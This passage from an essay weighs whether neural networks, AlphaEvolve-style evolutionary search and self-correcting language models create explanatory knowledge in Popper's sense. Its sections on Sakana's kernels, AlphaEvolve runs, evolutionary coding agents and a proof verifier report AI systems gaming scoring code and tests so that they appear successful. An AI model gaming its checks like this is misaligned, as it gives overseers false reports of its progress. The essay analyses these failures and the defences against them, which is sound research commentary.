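To find out how the network did this, the researchers made 100 small datasets for new tasks and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the network on each. The correct answers depended only on the bodies' masses, relative positions and velocities, which in Newton's mechanics determine everything that happens next. If the network had organised its predictions around these quantities, the copies should have treated similar states alike. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different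 answers for very similar ones.

Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression to search for a simple formula that fit its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five formulas.

| | Force law |
|---|---|
| Newton | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
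| Sample 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five leave out distance. The researchers also trained a network on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is no better.

To check whether the search for formulas was at fault, the researchers also ran it on a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples. But the comparison program made its predictions by looking up the two most similar known cases, which doesn't require an explanation of gravity. So even if the search had found Newton's law in the network's predictions, that would have been weak evidence that the network held such an explanation.

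In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force values for ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly. Their training had surely included Newton's law many times, so they contained the knowledge but failed to use it. Models have improved so much since then that this result doesn't show how well current ones would do.

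The orbit network also had little need to learn more than Kepler's laws. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and Kepler's laws were enough to predict it. The data contained nothing like Uranus's departures from its predicted orbit. Newton wanted to know why the orbits were ellipses, but the network was scored only on predicting the next position, so learning why would not have improved its score.

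### Newtonian forces after all

In February 2026 two groups reported finding forces inside such networks. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to the tokens. At the start of training, the network treats the 7,000 bins as unrelated symbols and has no information that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly during training. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from the network's internal representation of each token reached an R² of about 0.86. With positions encoded this imprecisely, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

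They made three changes. They fed in coordinates as plain numbers, added random noise to past positions during training so the network would learn to recover from small errors, and varied how many past positions it could use. They also used simpler data, with one planet per system and a sun of fixed mass. With 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse off the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well.

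The mathematics suggests why two positions had this effect. A planet that felt no force would move in a straight line at constant speed, so its next position would be twice the current one minus the previous one. Gravity bends the path, and for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (force / mass) × Δt²

The network already has the current and previous positions, so it only has to learn the force, and it can hardly predict well without computing something close to it. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's mechanics needs no more, so their own knowledge of physics helped the network find the force.

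The networks given 100 positions also predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing a network by accuracy alone would therefore have favored the Keplerian ones over the Newtonian ones.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reran the orbit study and changed the measurement instead of the training. They suspected that fine-tuning had damaged what it was supposed to reveal, so they left the weights unchanged and fitted a linear formula that estimates the force from the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear formula applied to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy depended on what the network had computed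 from them.

Part of their explanation is that the fine-tuning data came from systems whose star always had the same mass, which let the network discard information about speed and distance. This is plausible for the tests on our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues drew their five formulas from systems with stars of many masses. Internò and colleagues also recovered only part of Newton's law, a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and mass.

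Vafa and colleagues had already said they distrust this kind of evidence because a network may not use a quantity for anything, even if a researcher can read it off the network's activity. The two methods measure different things, so a network could do well on one and badly on the other.

A third result comes from *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a predictive model for many kinds of data, which was trained on simulated positions and velocities with no physical quantities labelled. The frequencies in its internal activity fell with the size of the orbit, a, as a^(−1.4991). Kepler's third law, which Kepler could not explain, gives a^(−1.5).

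A general-purpose network trained on orbits can therefore represent forces, but it is still true that accurate prediction does not by itself produce an explanation. In each of these studies, people who already knew the law looked for it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their network does not output Newton's equations, which leaves no written law to criticise. They speculate that a network with Newton's forces would cope with situations unlike its training data, which would be a sign of reach. One could test this by adding a second star.

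Some philosophers set a lower standard for understanding. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) counts a system as understanding something if its internal model tracks real regularities, connects stably to the thing it models, and supports reliable predictions. He thinks neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", made of pieces that work locally but do not combine into a few general principles. Five force laws for five samples would fit that description well. Freeborn does not claim that meeting his standard is enough for causal explanation, the kind Deutsch cares about.

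### Popper's induction machine

Liu and colleagues made the sort of choices that Popper thought every learning machine would depend on. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) imagined an "induction machine" that learns the laws of succession in a simple world, such as one made of sequences of coloured counters, from repetition. He had no doubt that someone could build it, but he denied that it would refute his claim that nobody learns by induction. He argued that its builders would have to solve the hardest part of the problem in advance, by deciding what the machine's world consisted of, which things in it counted as similar, and what kinds of law the machine could discover.

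In *Machine Guessing*, David Miller, a philosopher who defends a strict version of Popper's view, develops the point about similarity by asking what someone learns when an action turns out well. Suppose a hiker eats a red berry by a stream at noon and feels refreshed. The lesson could be about red things, berries, streams or noon. The experience alone does not show which, so the hiker has to guess what would count as repeating it.

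A mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem supports them. Roughly, if any rule could have produced the data, no learning method does better than any other on average. So a method that succeeds in the real world must favour some rules over others before it sees the data. Vafa and colleagues built their test on this theorem to find out which rules their network favoured.

Still, the orbit network fits Popper's description less well than the counter machine does. The network's builders treated neighbouring bins as unrelated, but it learned part of the map in training anyway. So a machine can learn some similarities that its builders did not supply. They had to choose the kind of network, the coordinates and the score, but these choices ruled out far less than a list of possible laws would.

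### Whether training is induction

Donald Gillies, a graduate student in Popper's department in the 1960s, drew the opposite conclusion from machine learning. In *Artificial intelligence and scientific method*, Gillies (1996) presented the dispute as between Popper and Francis Bacon, who had hoped for a nearly mechanical way of getting laws from observations. By the 1990s, programs could take in examples and return general rules that held up on new cases. Gillies argued that these programs made inductive inferences and that Popper was therefore wrong to call induction a myth. Gillies and Gillies (2020) returned to the question with newer programs in *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy of Science from the 1990s to 2020*. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) also describes neural networks as a form of computer induction, but it distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowledge with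 a rationale, and finds that these networks generally provide only know-how.

Miller rejects Gillies's argument and grants only that learning machines may be "an impressive engineering feat". Stephan Hartmann, who is not a Popperian, raised a related objection to Gillies's claims about Bayesian networks, a tool for reasoning with probabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Methodological Implications* (2004), he pointed out that quantum mechanics developed within one particular interpretation, and that its success does not prove that interpretation right. Similarly, a program can work well even if its builders incorrectly describe what it does.

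Much of this dispute is about what "induction" means. Machine learning is induction if the word covers any process that produces generalisations from data, and Popper never doubted that such machines were possible. But no network performs induction in the stricter sense of getting a general theory from observations without assuming anything first. Gillies is right that Popper's slogan sounds odd next to a working learning program, but the program does not show that anyone can learn from repetition alone.

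Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. For example, a toy network might have a single weight w and multiply its input by w. If the input 2 should give 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus shows that the slope of the error at this point is −16, so the error falls as w rises. The training program raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. Now w is 1.8, the output is 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. After more steps, w settles close to 3. The training program for the orbit network adjusted 109 million weights at once in the same way.

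This process starts from arbitrary weights, compares their output with the data and corrects the error. No step infers a law from a list of cases. In their 2021 paper *Induction, Popper, and Machine Learning*, Nielson and the researcher Daniel Elton likewise regard most AI algorithms as trial and error. *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* contains a Popperian reply to the paper.

Trial and error is the better description, but it is a weak kind by Popper's standards. The slope gives each correction a direction, unlike mutations, which are blind. More importantly, an error only adjusts the weights slightly and never refutes anything. Hartmann makes this point about statistical estimates, saying that someone who revises an estimate in light of new data has modified the old one, not tested and rejected it. A network with 109 million adjustable numbers can be made to fit a great many different worlds,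 so it is very easy to vary.

In the orbit studies, the researchers, not the network, did the criticism in Popper's fuller sense. Vafa and colleagues tried plain coordinates but dropped them when they found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues guessed that the coordinates had failed because small errors built up. They tested this by adding noise, and coordinates then did better than tokens at every amount of data they tried.

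### Rules that a network must keep or reject whole

In *Explanatory Learning* (2022), Norelli, Mariani and colleagues tried to make this kind of rejection part of what the network itself does. They cite Deutsch's view that criticism works only if people keep or reject a conjecture instead of adjusting it to fit each new observation. The paper came out before ChatGPT, and its networks are small by today's standards.

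They tested the idea in Odeen, an artificial world based on the board game Zendo. An Odeen structure is a row of six places. Each place is empty or holds a red or blue shape: a square, a pyramid pointing up or a pyramid pointing down. That gives seven options per place and 7⁶ = 117,649 structures. A secret rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", determines which structures are labelled green and which are labelled red. The player sees 32 labelled structures and has to label 1,176 others correctly. The designers created a small language for writing the rules, and it can express about 25,000 of them.

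Their design, the Critical Rationalist Network, has two parts. A conjecture generator looks at the 32 coloured structures and writes a rule. An interpreter takes a rule and a structure and decides whether the structure satisfies the rule. The interpreter learns the meaning of words such as "touching" from 1,438 example rules, each with coloured structures. In a new game, the generator writes 300 rules, the interpreter applies each to the 32 structures, and the system keeps the rule that gets the most colours right. It then uses that rule to colour the remaining structures. The weights of both parts stay fixed during the game, so the system cannot rescue a failing rule by adjusting it.

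For comparison, the researchers built two networks they called empiricist. The "radical" one predicts the colour of a new structure directly from the 32 examples, without writing a rule. The "conscious" one also writes a rule, but its predictions don't have to agree with that rule. All three networks had a similar number of weights and the same training data, and played 1,132 games with rules that had not appeared in training in any wording.

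| Network | Colours correct | Rule identified from the colours | Written rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Rationalist | 98.0% | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| Conscious empiricist | 90.5% | 22.5% | 3.5% |
| Radical empiricist | 89.8% | 15.6% | none written |

In the middle column, a game counts as won if the network's colours were closer to those of the true rule than to those of any other rule. The radical empiricist got almost nine in ten colours right but acted on the true rule in fewer than one game in six. The orbit results were similar, in that good predictions showed little about whether the network had found the law behind them.

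The researchers had also kept the phrase "exactly two" out of the training rules, which contained only "exactly one", "at least two" and "at most two". The Critical Rationalist Network still solved 40 per cent of the 72 games that needed that phrase, compared with 4 and 0 per cent for its rivals. A stricter version of the system discards every rule that gets any of the 32 colours wrong, and answers "unknown" if no rule is left. It found the right rule in 861 games and answered "unknown" in the other 271.

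The comparison is not quite even, because the Critical Rationalist Network could check 300 guesses and its rivals could check none, although checking was the idea under test. As a next step, Norelli and colleagues proposed letting players choose which structures to examine, as Zendo players do. Later systems use both ideas, though they may not have taken them from this paper. Designers now commonly have a language model write the candidates and a separate program test them, and some systems also choose their own experiments.

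### The five questions applied

Both results were rediscoveries, since people had already written down Newton's law and the grammar of Odeen's rules. But the networks did not copy them from a text. The orbit networks received only numbers, and the Odeen network wrote rules that were not in its training set.

The checks differed in strength. Comparing predictions with simulated positions could rule out bad ones, but it could not decide between Kepler's laws and Newton's, which give the same orbits for all the data. In Odeen, the designers chose the 32 structures so that only one rule, however it was worded, fitted them all. The weak point is the interpreter, which learned from the same examples as the generator. After training on only 500 rules, it got about 92 per cent of colours right even when given the correct rule, so it could easily have rejected a true rule or passed a false one.

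When a guess fails in Odeen, the generator isn't told which structure contradicted the rule, and the failure doesn't affect its next guess. A person playing Zendo would look at that structure and revise the rule. Gradient descent passes on more information about an error, because it gives the direction and size of the change to each weight, though not a reason that anyone could state. In this respect, the network built on Popper's rules follows his schema less closely than ordinary training does.

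Only the researchers questioned the standards of success; neither network could have done so. Norelli and colleagues saw that a wrong rule could share 99 per cent of its colours with the right one, so they added a stricter score. Liu and colleagues argued that accurate prediction was not enough.

The orbit networks produced a working result and an internal quantity that a physicist can recognise. A winning Odeen rule is closer to an explanation because it states what determines the colours. It is also hard to vary, since changing "exactly" to "at least" would give some structures the wrong colour. It has reach over the 117,617 structures the player did not see at the start, but none outside Odeen. When the designers wrote the grammar, they also fixed every theory the network could propose, much as Popper said the builders of an induction machine would. A language model writes in ordinary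 language and program code, for which nobody has listed the possible theories in advance.

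## AlphaEvolve: a model guesses and a fixed program selects

Since 2023 researchers have searched for new mathematics using language models, which can write any program. The model writes many candidate programs, and a separate check, the verifier, keeps those that do well. This design is usually called generate-and-verify. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) was an early example, and AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is a more powerful successor.

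### One turn of the cycle

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a scoring function. The starting program can be very crude. The scoring function is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers. Markers in the starting program show which parts the model may change, and the scoring function is outside those parts.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains a network to recognise images. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of earlier programs with their scores. It puts a few good ones into a prompt, with an instruction to the model to improve the current program. In the example, an earlier program had classified 79.6 per cent of the images correctly and the current one 86.2 per cent. The model writes that the network has only three blocks of layers and that more blocks would let it learn more complex features.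 It then writes an edit, giving the lines to remove and their replacements. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program, stores it with its score and draws from the database again for the next prompt.

The database also keeps programs that differ from the best one so far, because a search that discards all but the best soon has only near-copies to build on. To save computing time, users can set easy tests that a candidate must pass before it moves on to those that need more computation.

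FunSearch ran the same loop on a smaller scale. It evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples from the model, where FunSearch needed millions. FunSearch's prompts contained little besides earlier programs, but AlphaEvolve's can also include the results of running them, research papers and the user's advice.

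In many problems the evolving program searches for an answer within a time limit instead of constructing it directly, and its score is the score of the best answer it finds. One slow call to the model can then start a search that goes through millions of candidates with little compute.

### What these systems have found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The method works for complex numbers. The textbook method takes four multiplications for each of the 16 entries in the answer, or 64 in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it to 4×4 matrices, treated as 2×2 grids of smaller blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work block by block on larger matrices. Among methods that do,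 AlphaEvolve's was the first improvement in 56 years. The model rewrote a search program over 15 edits, and that program, rather than the model itself, found the 48 products. The scoring code rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number, so the method is exact, and anyone can check it by multiplying out.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, the Fields medalist Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36, leaving eight where it fell short. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but that the team had needed only a day or two, often in fields they did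 not know well. Georgiev and colleagues think the system excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

In March 2026, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to raise the lower bounds on nine Ramsey numbers (*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*). The Ramsey number R(4,19), for example, is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either four who all know one another or 19 who are all strangers to one another. Mathematicians knew it was at least 213. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 218 guests with neither group, so R(4,19) is at least 219.

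DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, as its verifier. Zhang (2026) reported in October, in *挑战厄多斯难题* ("Taking on the Erdős problems"), that the system attempted 353 open problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, two of which had been open for more than 50 years. It also settled 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The full version can use evolutionary search to coordinate several agents. But a basic version, which relied mainly on a commercial language model and Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it needed more computing power for the harder ones. For these problems, at least, the language model and the proof checker mattered more than the evolutionary search.

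### Popper's schema with a single problem

In Popper's schema, the user's problem is P1, the candidate programs are tentative theories, and scoring them is error elimination. But the cycle doesn't produce a new problem, P2. AlphaEvolve keeps returning to P1 with a better starting program until the user stops it.

The cycle also resembles biological evolution, with edits as the mutations and the score determining what survives. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch says biological evolution creates knowledge. For example, the genes for an eye contain knowledge of how to focus light, though nobody put it there. But he thinks such knowledge is never explanatory, and the genes for an eye contain no explanation of why a curved lens bends light to a point. He also thinks it rarely reaches far beyond the conditions in which it evolved.

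He was more doubtful about evolution inside computers, and suspected that programmers' knowledge explained what such programs appeared to discover. The 48-step method counts against that suspicion, as do AlphaZero's moves. DeepMind's researchers supplied a standard search program to start from, but not the method.

Unlike a mutation, an edit draws on the code and mathematics that the model has learned from, and the model often gives a reason for it, as it did for the image network. A run of AlphaEvolve may therefore contain many small explanations of why a change should help. The score depends on the results of running the code, not on the comments, so a program with a false rationale beats one with a true rationale if it scores higher. A good reason can help only indirectly, by leading to better edits.

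### A hypercube that nobody had asked for

Most evolved programs are hard to learn from. Some are thousands of lines long, and many work only for the case that produced them. Nagda and colleagues found that a search program that succeeded with one Ramsey number did not seem to succeed with others, even when run for a reasonably long time. FunSearch's most famous result was an unusually large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) say they have no satisfying explanation for the set's size and that there may not be one.

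Ellenberg and colleagues' own project turned out differently. A permutation is an ordering of n items, and swapping two items turns one permutation into another. If you can get from one permutation to another by swaps that each increase the disorder, all the permutations between them form a Bruhat interval. Ellenberg and colleagues wanted intervals with a large d-invariant, a number that roughly measures how complicated an interval is. Their best construction gave 2n − 4 for even n, and they did not know whether a larger value was possible.

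They first tried FunSearch, at a total cost of about ten dollars. Then Adam Wagner of DeepMind ran AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight, and it produced about 50 lines of code. According to Quanta Magazine, Ellenberg noticed that the program shrinks to about five lines when n is a power of two. The result is a simple pair of permutations. The first lists the numbers from 0 to n − 1 with their binary digits reversed. For n = 8, the number 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4, and the whole list becomes 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second permutation is the same list backwards.

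Within a few days the mathematicians had worked out why this pair does so well. A permutation of eight items can be drawn as an 8×8 grid with one mark in each row and column. The grid can be cut into eight equal rectangles of size 8×1, 4×2, 2×4 or 1×8. A permutation lies between the two exactly when every rectangle contains one mark, whichever shape is used. A block twice that size therefore contains two marks, which can slope either up or down. There are 12 such blocks, and the slope in each can be chosen independently, so the interval consists of 2¹² = 4,096 permutations, arranged like the corners of a 12-dimensional cube.

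For n = 2ᵐ, the number of switches, which is also the d-invariant, is m × 2ᵐ⁻¹. With 1,024 items, this formula gives 5,120, while the old construction gives 2,044.

By Deutsch's standards this is a good explanation. It is hard to vary, because a permutation that puts two marks in one of the small rectangles falls outside the interval. It also has reach, since a similar pattern works in base 3 and other bases, and the result gives a new bound in the theory of cluster algebras, a different part of mathematics. The same evenly spread permutations had already appeared in numerical methods for finance, where nobody seems to have noticed that they form an interval. In October, *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) conjectured a general criterion for which intervals are hypercubes.

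People supplied this explanation. The score rewarded a large d-invariant, and Ellenberg told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues "didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes". The mathematicians asked why a hypercube was there, and their question is a good example of Popper's P2. AlphaEvolve contributed a program simple enough to make the pattern visible. Georgiev and colleagues found that they could encourage such programs by scoring AlphaEvolve on a wide range of cases but showing it solutions only for small ones.

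A second model can sometimes explain what AlphaEvolve finds. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. They gave the resulting programs to Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, and asked for a formula for the size of the sets. In three dimensions, Deep Think found a formula and proved it, and DeepMind's AlphaProof formalized the proof. In four dimensions, the formula contained an awkward error term. Deep Think's proof related this term to elliptic curves, a well-studied family of equations, which explains why the term grows as it does. The mathematicians had to check that proof by hand. Deutsch could still say that the evolutionary cycle explained nothing, but he would need a different argument to say the same of Deep Think.

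### The kernels that were too fast

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary selection. It wrote kernels, small programs that carry out the basic operations of AI models on Nvidia's graphics chips. To score well, a kernel had to give the same output as a trusted version and run faster. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times on some common operations.

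Users of the social network X tried the kernels and soon found problems. One measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code and pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice "with wildly different results", which should have made the company stop and think. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* recounts both findings. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, describes how a user examined some of the kernels and traced the problem to a memory flaw in the test code, which had let the kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this the same week. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, it apologised, said it had made the tests more robust and promised to revise its results.

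Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one way such a flaw can arise, which is when the test code runs the trusted version first and then reads the candidate's output from the same region of memory. A candidate kernel that does nothing is extremely fast and still passes with a perfect match, because the test reads the trusted answer left in memory.

AlphaEvolve's users have met similar problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. One mathematician's run produced a new type of list whose "length" had a different meaning, which misled the scoring code. Another mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Georgiev and colleagues describe problems in which a function had to be positive everywhere but the scoring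 code tested it only at certain points, so a function could pass and still be negative between them.

"Cheating" suggests an intention to deceive, but the cycle doesn't need one. Selecting for high scores also favours programs that exploit errors in the scoring, and a longer search has more chances to find one. Sakana's scoring relied on the theory that any kernel that scores well is correct and fast. A kernel that does nothing and still scores well refutes that theory. A Popperian would count this discovery as progress, but the system could only record the kernel as a success and use it as a model for later ones. It had no way to criticise the score, whereas Beyer could because he compared the two benchmark runs and saw that they could not both be right.

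### Who can revise the score

Defenders of these systems can reply that people revise the scores all the time. Bäuerle and colleagues quote an exchange about a run that was making no progress because its score changed only when the number of planes in a construction changed. The user suggested giving credit for near misses. A member of the development team then proposed a heavy penalty for anything the planes failed to cover, so that the search could explore but would still favour complete solutions. The Stanford lab likewise revised its tests after collecting examples of kernels that had passed when they should have failed. If "the system" includes its users, it does criticise its own standards, and Deutsch's objection applies only to the automatic part.

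A second model can do some of this work. AlphaEvolve's interface includes a critique agent, a language model that looks for loopholes in the scoring code before a run starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common loopholes, but its instructions mostly list ones the developers had already met, and new ones still appeared during runs. Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity. These grades can be wrong, and Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited.

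Another safeguard is a second set of tests that the search never uses. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses such tests to tell real progress from apparent progress. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, took programs from four systems that work much like AlphaEvolve and rescored them on the private tests of a programming competition. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems, meaning that their programs suited the visible tests better than the task. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests although its public score had risen.

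The second score could also be questioned, and so could any check on it, without end. Popper's comparison with a jury applies here too, since checking has to stop somewhere and a later objection can reopen the case. But when only the users can change a scoring function, the case can be reopened only while they are still checking.

### The five questions for evolved programs

Even within one study, some guesses were new and others were not. No publication contained the 48-step method or the nine Ramsey bounds, but for the two smallest Ramsey numbers, the model reproduced the known answers from memory. The four-dimensional Kakeya construction is harder to classify because it closely resembles one in a paper that the researchers had not given to AlphaEvolve, and the model may have been trained on that paper. Users sometimes supply hints along with the question. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve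 found much better constructions as soon as the researchers told it what size was possible.

The scoring function is independent of the model, which is an advantage over asking the model whether its answer is right. The size of this advantage depends on the problem. Ordinary code can examine every group of four guests, or multiply out a matrix formula in full, and so catch any wrong candidate. If the code tests only selected points or inputs, a wrong candidate can pass.

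The prompt can show the model how earlier programs performed, but it seldom includes the reason a program failed. In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, about 30 per cent of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically only five turns before. Someone who remembered why a line had failed would not keep putting it back. The most common edit changed a number and left the method alone. When Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numbers automatically, 13 of 15 did at least as well as the run's final result.

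None of these systems evaluates its own standard of success. EvoX, one of the four in that study, comes closest because it changes its search strategy during a run, but it still rates each strategy by the score it was built to raise.

Selection usually leaves a working result. The hypercube program also led to an explanation, because it happened to be simple and five mathematicians wanted to know why it worked. Unless a user adds brevity to the score, a five-line program that reveals a pattern gets the same score as a 50-line program that gives the same output but hides the pattern.

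## Models that criticise their own answers

AlphaEvolve's scoring code can reject a program without giving any reason. Language models can put criticism into words and apply it to text they wrote themselves. Popper thought that putting a thought into words makes it an object open to criticism, including by its author. Writers often do this when they reread a page the next morning and find a gap in the argument. A language model could do something similar, because its earlier output comes back to it as input, in the same form as anyone else's text. Whether it then finds its own mistakes has to be tested by experiment, and the results have changed a good deal since 2023.

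### Revising without help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. The models were not told whether their first answer was right. On a sample of 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 got 95.5 per cent right at first, 91.5 per cent after one round of review and 89.0 per cent after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and the request to look for problems may have pushed the model toward one of them.

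Earlier studies had reported that self-correction helped. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on the answer key, because the experimenters had used it to stop the revisions as soon as an answer was right. With revisions stopped this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. The model corrected about a third of its wrong answers (8.4 points out of 24.1) and had no chance to change the right ones.

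The paper also raises the question of why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer straight away. One reason is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with the factors of 8,051. Another is that a model writes from left to right, so it may write a bad step before the step's absurd consequence appears. Self-correction is therefore not paradoxical, but it needs a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones.

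### How much a critic has to know

A little algebra shows what that requires. Let p be the share of first answers that are right. The critic flags wrong answers at rate s and right answers at rate f. The model revises every flagged answer, and a share r of its revisions are right. The new accuracy is

p(1 − f) + [pf + (1 − p)s] × r

where the first term counts the right answers left alone and the square bracket counts everything the model revises.

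Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and its revisions are also right 60 per cent of the time. The critic flags half of the wrong answers (s = 0.5) and a fifth of the right ones (f = 0.2). The model then revises 20 wrong answers and 12 right ones, leaving the other 48 right answers unchanged. On average, 19.2 of the 32 revisions are right, so accuracy rises from 60 to 67.2 per cent.

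Now suppose the critic also flags half of the right answers. It sends back 20 wrong answers and 30 right ones, and 30 of the 50 revisions come out right. With the 30 right answers it left alone, the total is 60 again. When r = p and s = f, accuracy stays the same however many answers the critic flags. The critic's objections may be fluent and detailed, but they carry no information about which answers are wrong, so the model might as well have redone half of its answers at random. Popper defined criticism by its aim of finding and removing errors, and objections that turn up equally often for right and wrong answers do not serve that aim.

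Accuracy can also rise without informative criticism, if the revisions are better than the first answers (r greater than p). Huang and colleagues found an example in a constrained writing task. An earlier method had appeared to raise scores from 53.0 to 61.1 through self-correction, but its revision instructions contained more information about the task than the original ones. When Huang and colleagues gave the fuller instructions at the start, the first drafts scored 81.8, and revising lowered the score to 75.1.

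The change in accuracy is the share of answers repaired minus the share spoiled:

(1 − p)sr − pf(1 − r)

This makes it hard for a critic to improve a set of answers that are already mostly right. GPT-4 had 191 right answers and nine wrong ones in its sample of 200. If half of all revisions come out right, a critic that caught all nine errors would gain 4.5 right answers. If it also flagged one in 20 of the right answers, revising those would lose nearly 4.8.

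Huang and colleagues concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". Their figures show that unaided review did more harm than good, but this does not quite establish their conclusion. A critic that is several times more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one can still lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right. The models of 2023 may therefore have had some ability to detect their own errors, though too little to be useful.

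### Training the critic

Since then developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason. If reasoning that includes a check reaches the right final answer more often than reasoning without one, training makes such checks more common. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of training raised models' results from poor to near-perfect within a year on AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions that ask for a final answer. The same models were much worse at judging proofs, and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Faulty reasoning can still produce a right answer, and a proof has no final answer to compare with a key.

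*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes another weakness, which it calls a blind spot. A model that corrects a mistake in a user's message may leave the same mistake in its own answer. It has the knowledge to find the error but does not apply it. On Popper's account, a sentence is equally open to criticism whoever wrote it, so an author who can see only other people's errors has not yet learned to treat their own words as an object of criticism.

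Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained a model called the verifier to find faults in proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had another model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians', so it earned 0.5 if it gave 0.5 to a proof they had scored 0.

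This reward had a loophole, because a verifier could still earn full marks if it gave a bad proof the right score but invented the faults. So the researchers trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the score, and they multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgment. The average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier graded the lists, so some of the rise may only show that the verifier learned to write lists the meta-verifier rates highly.

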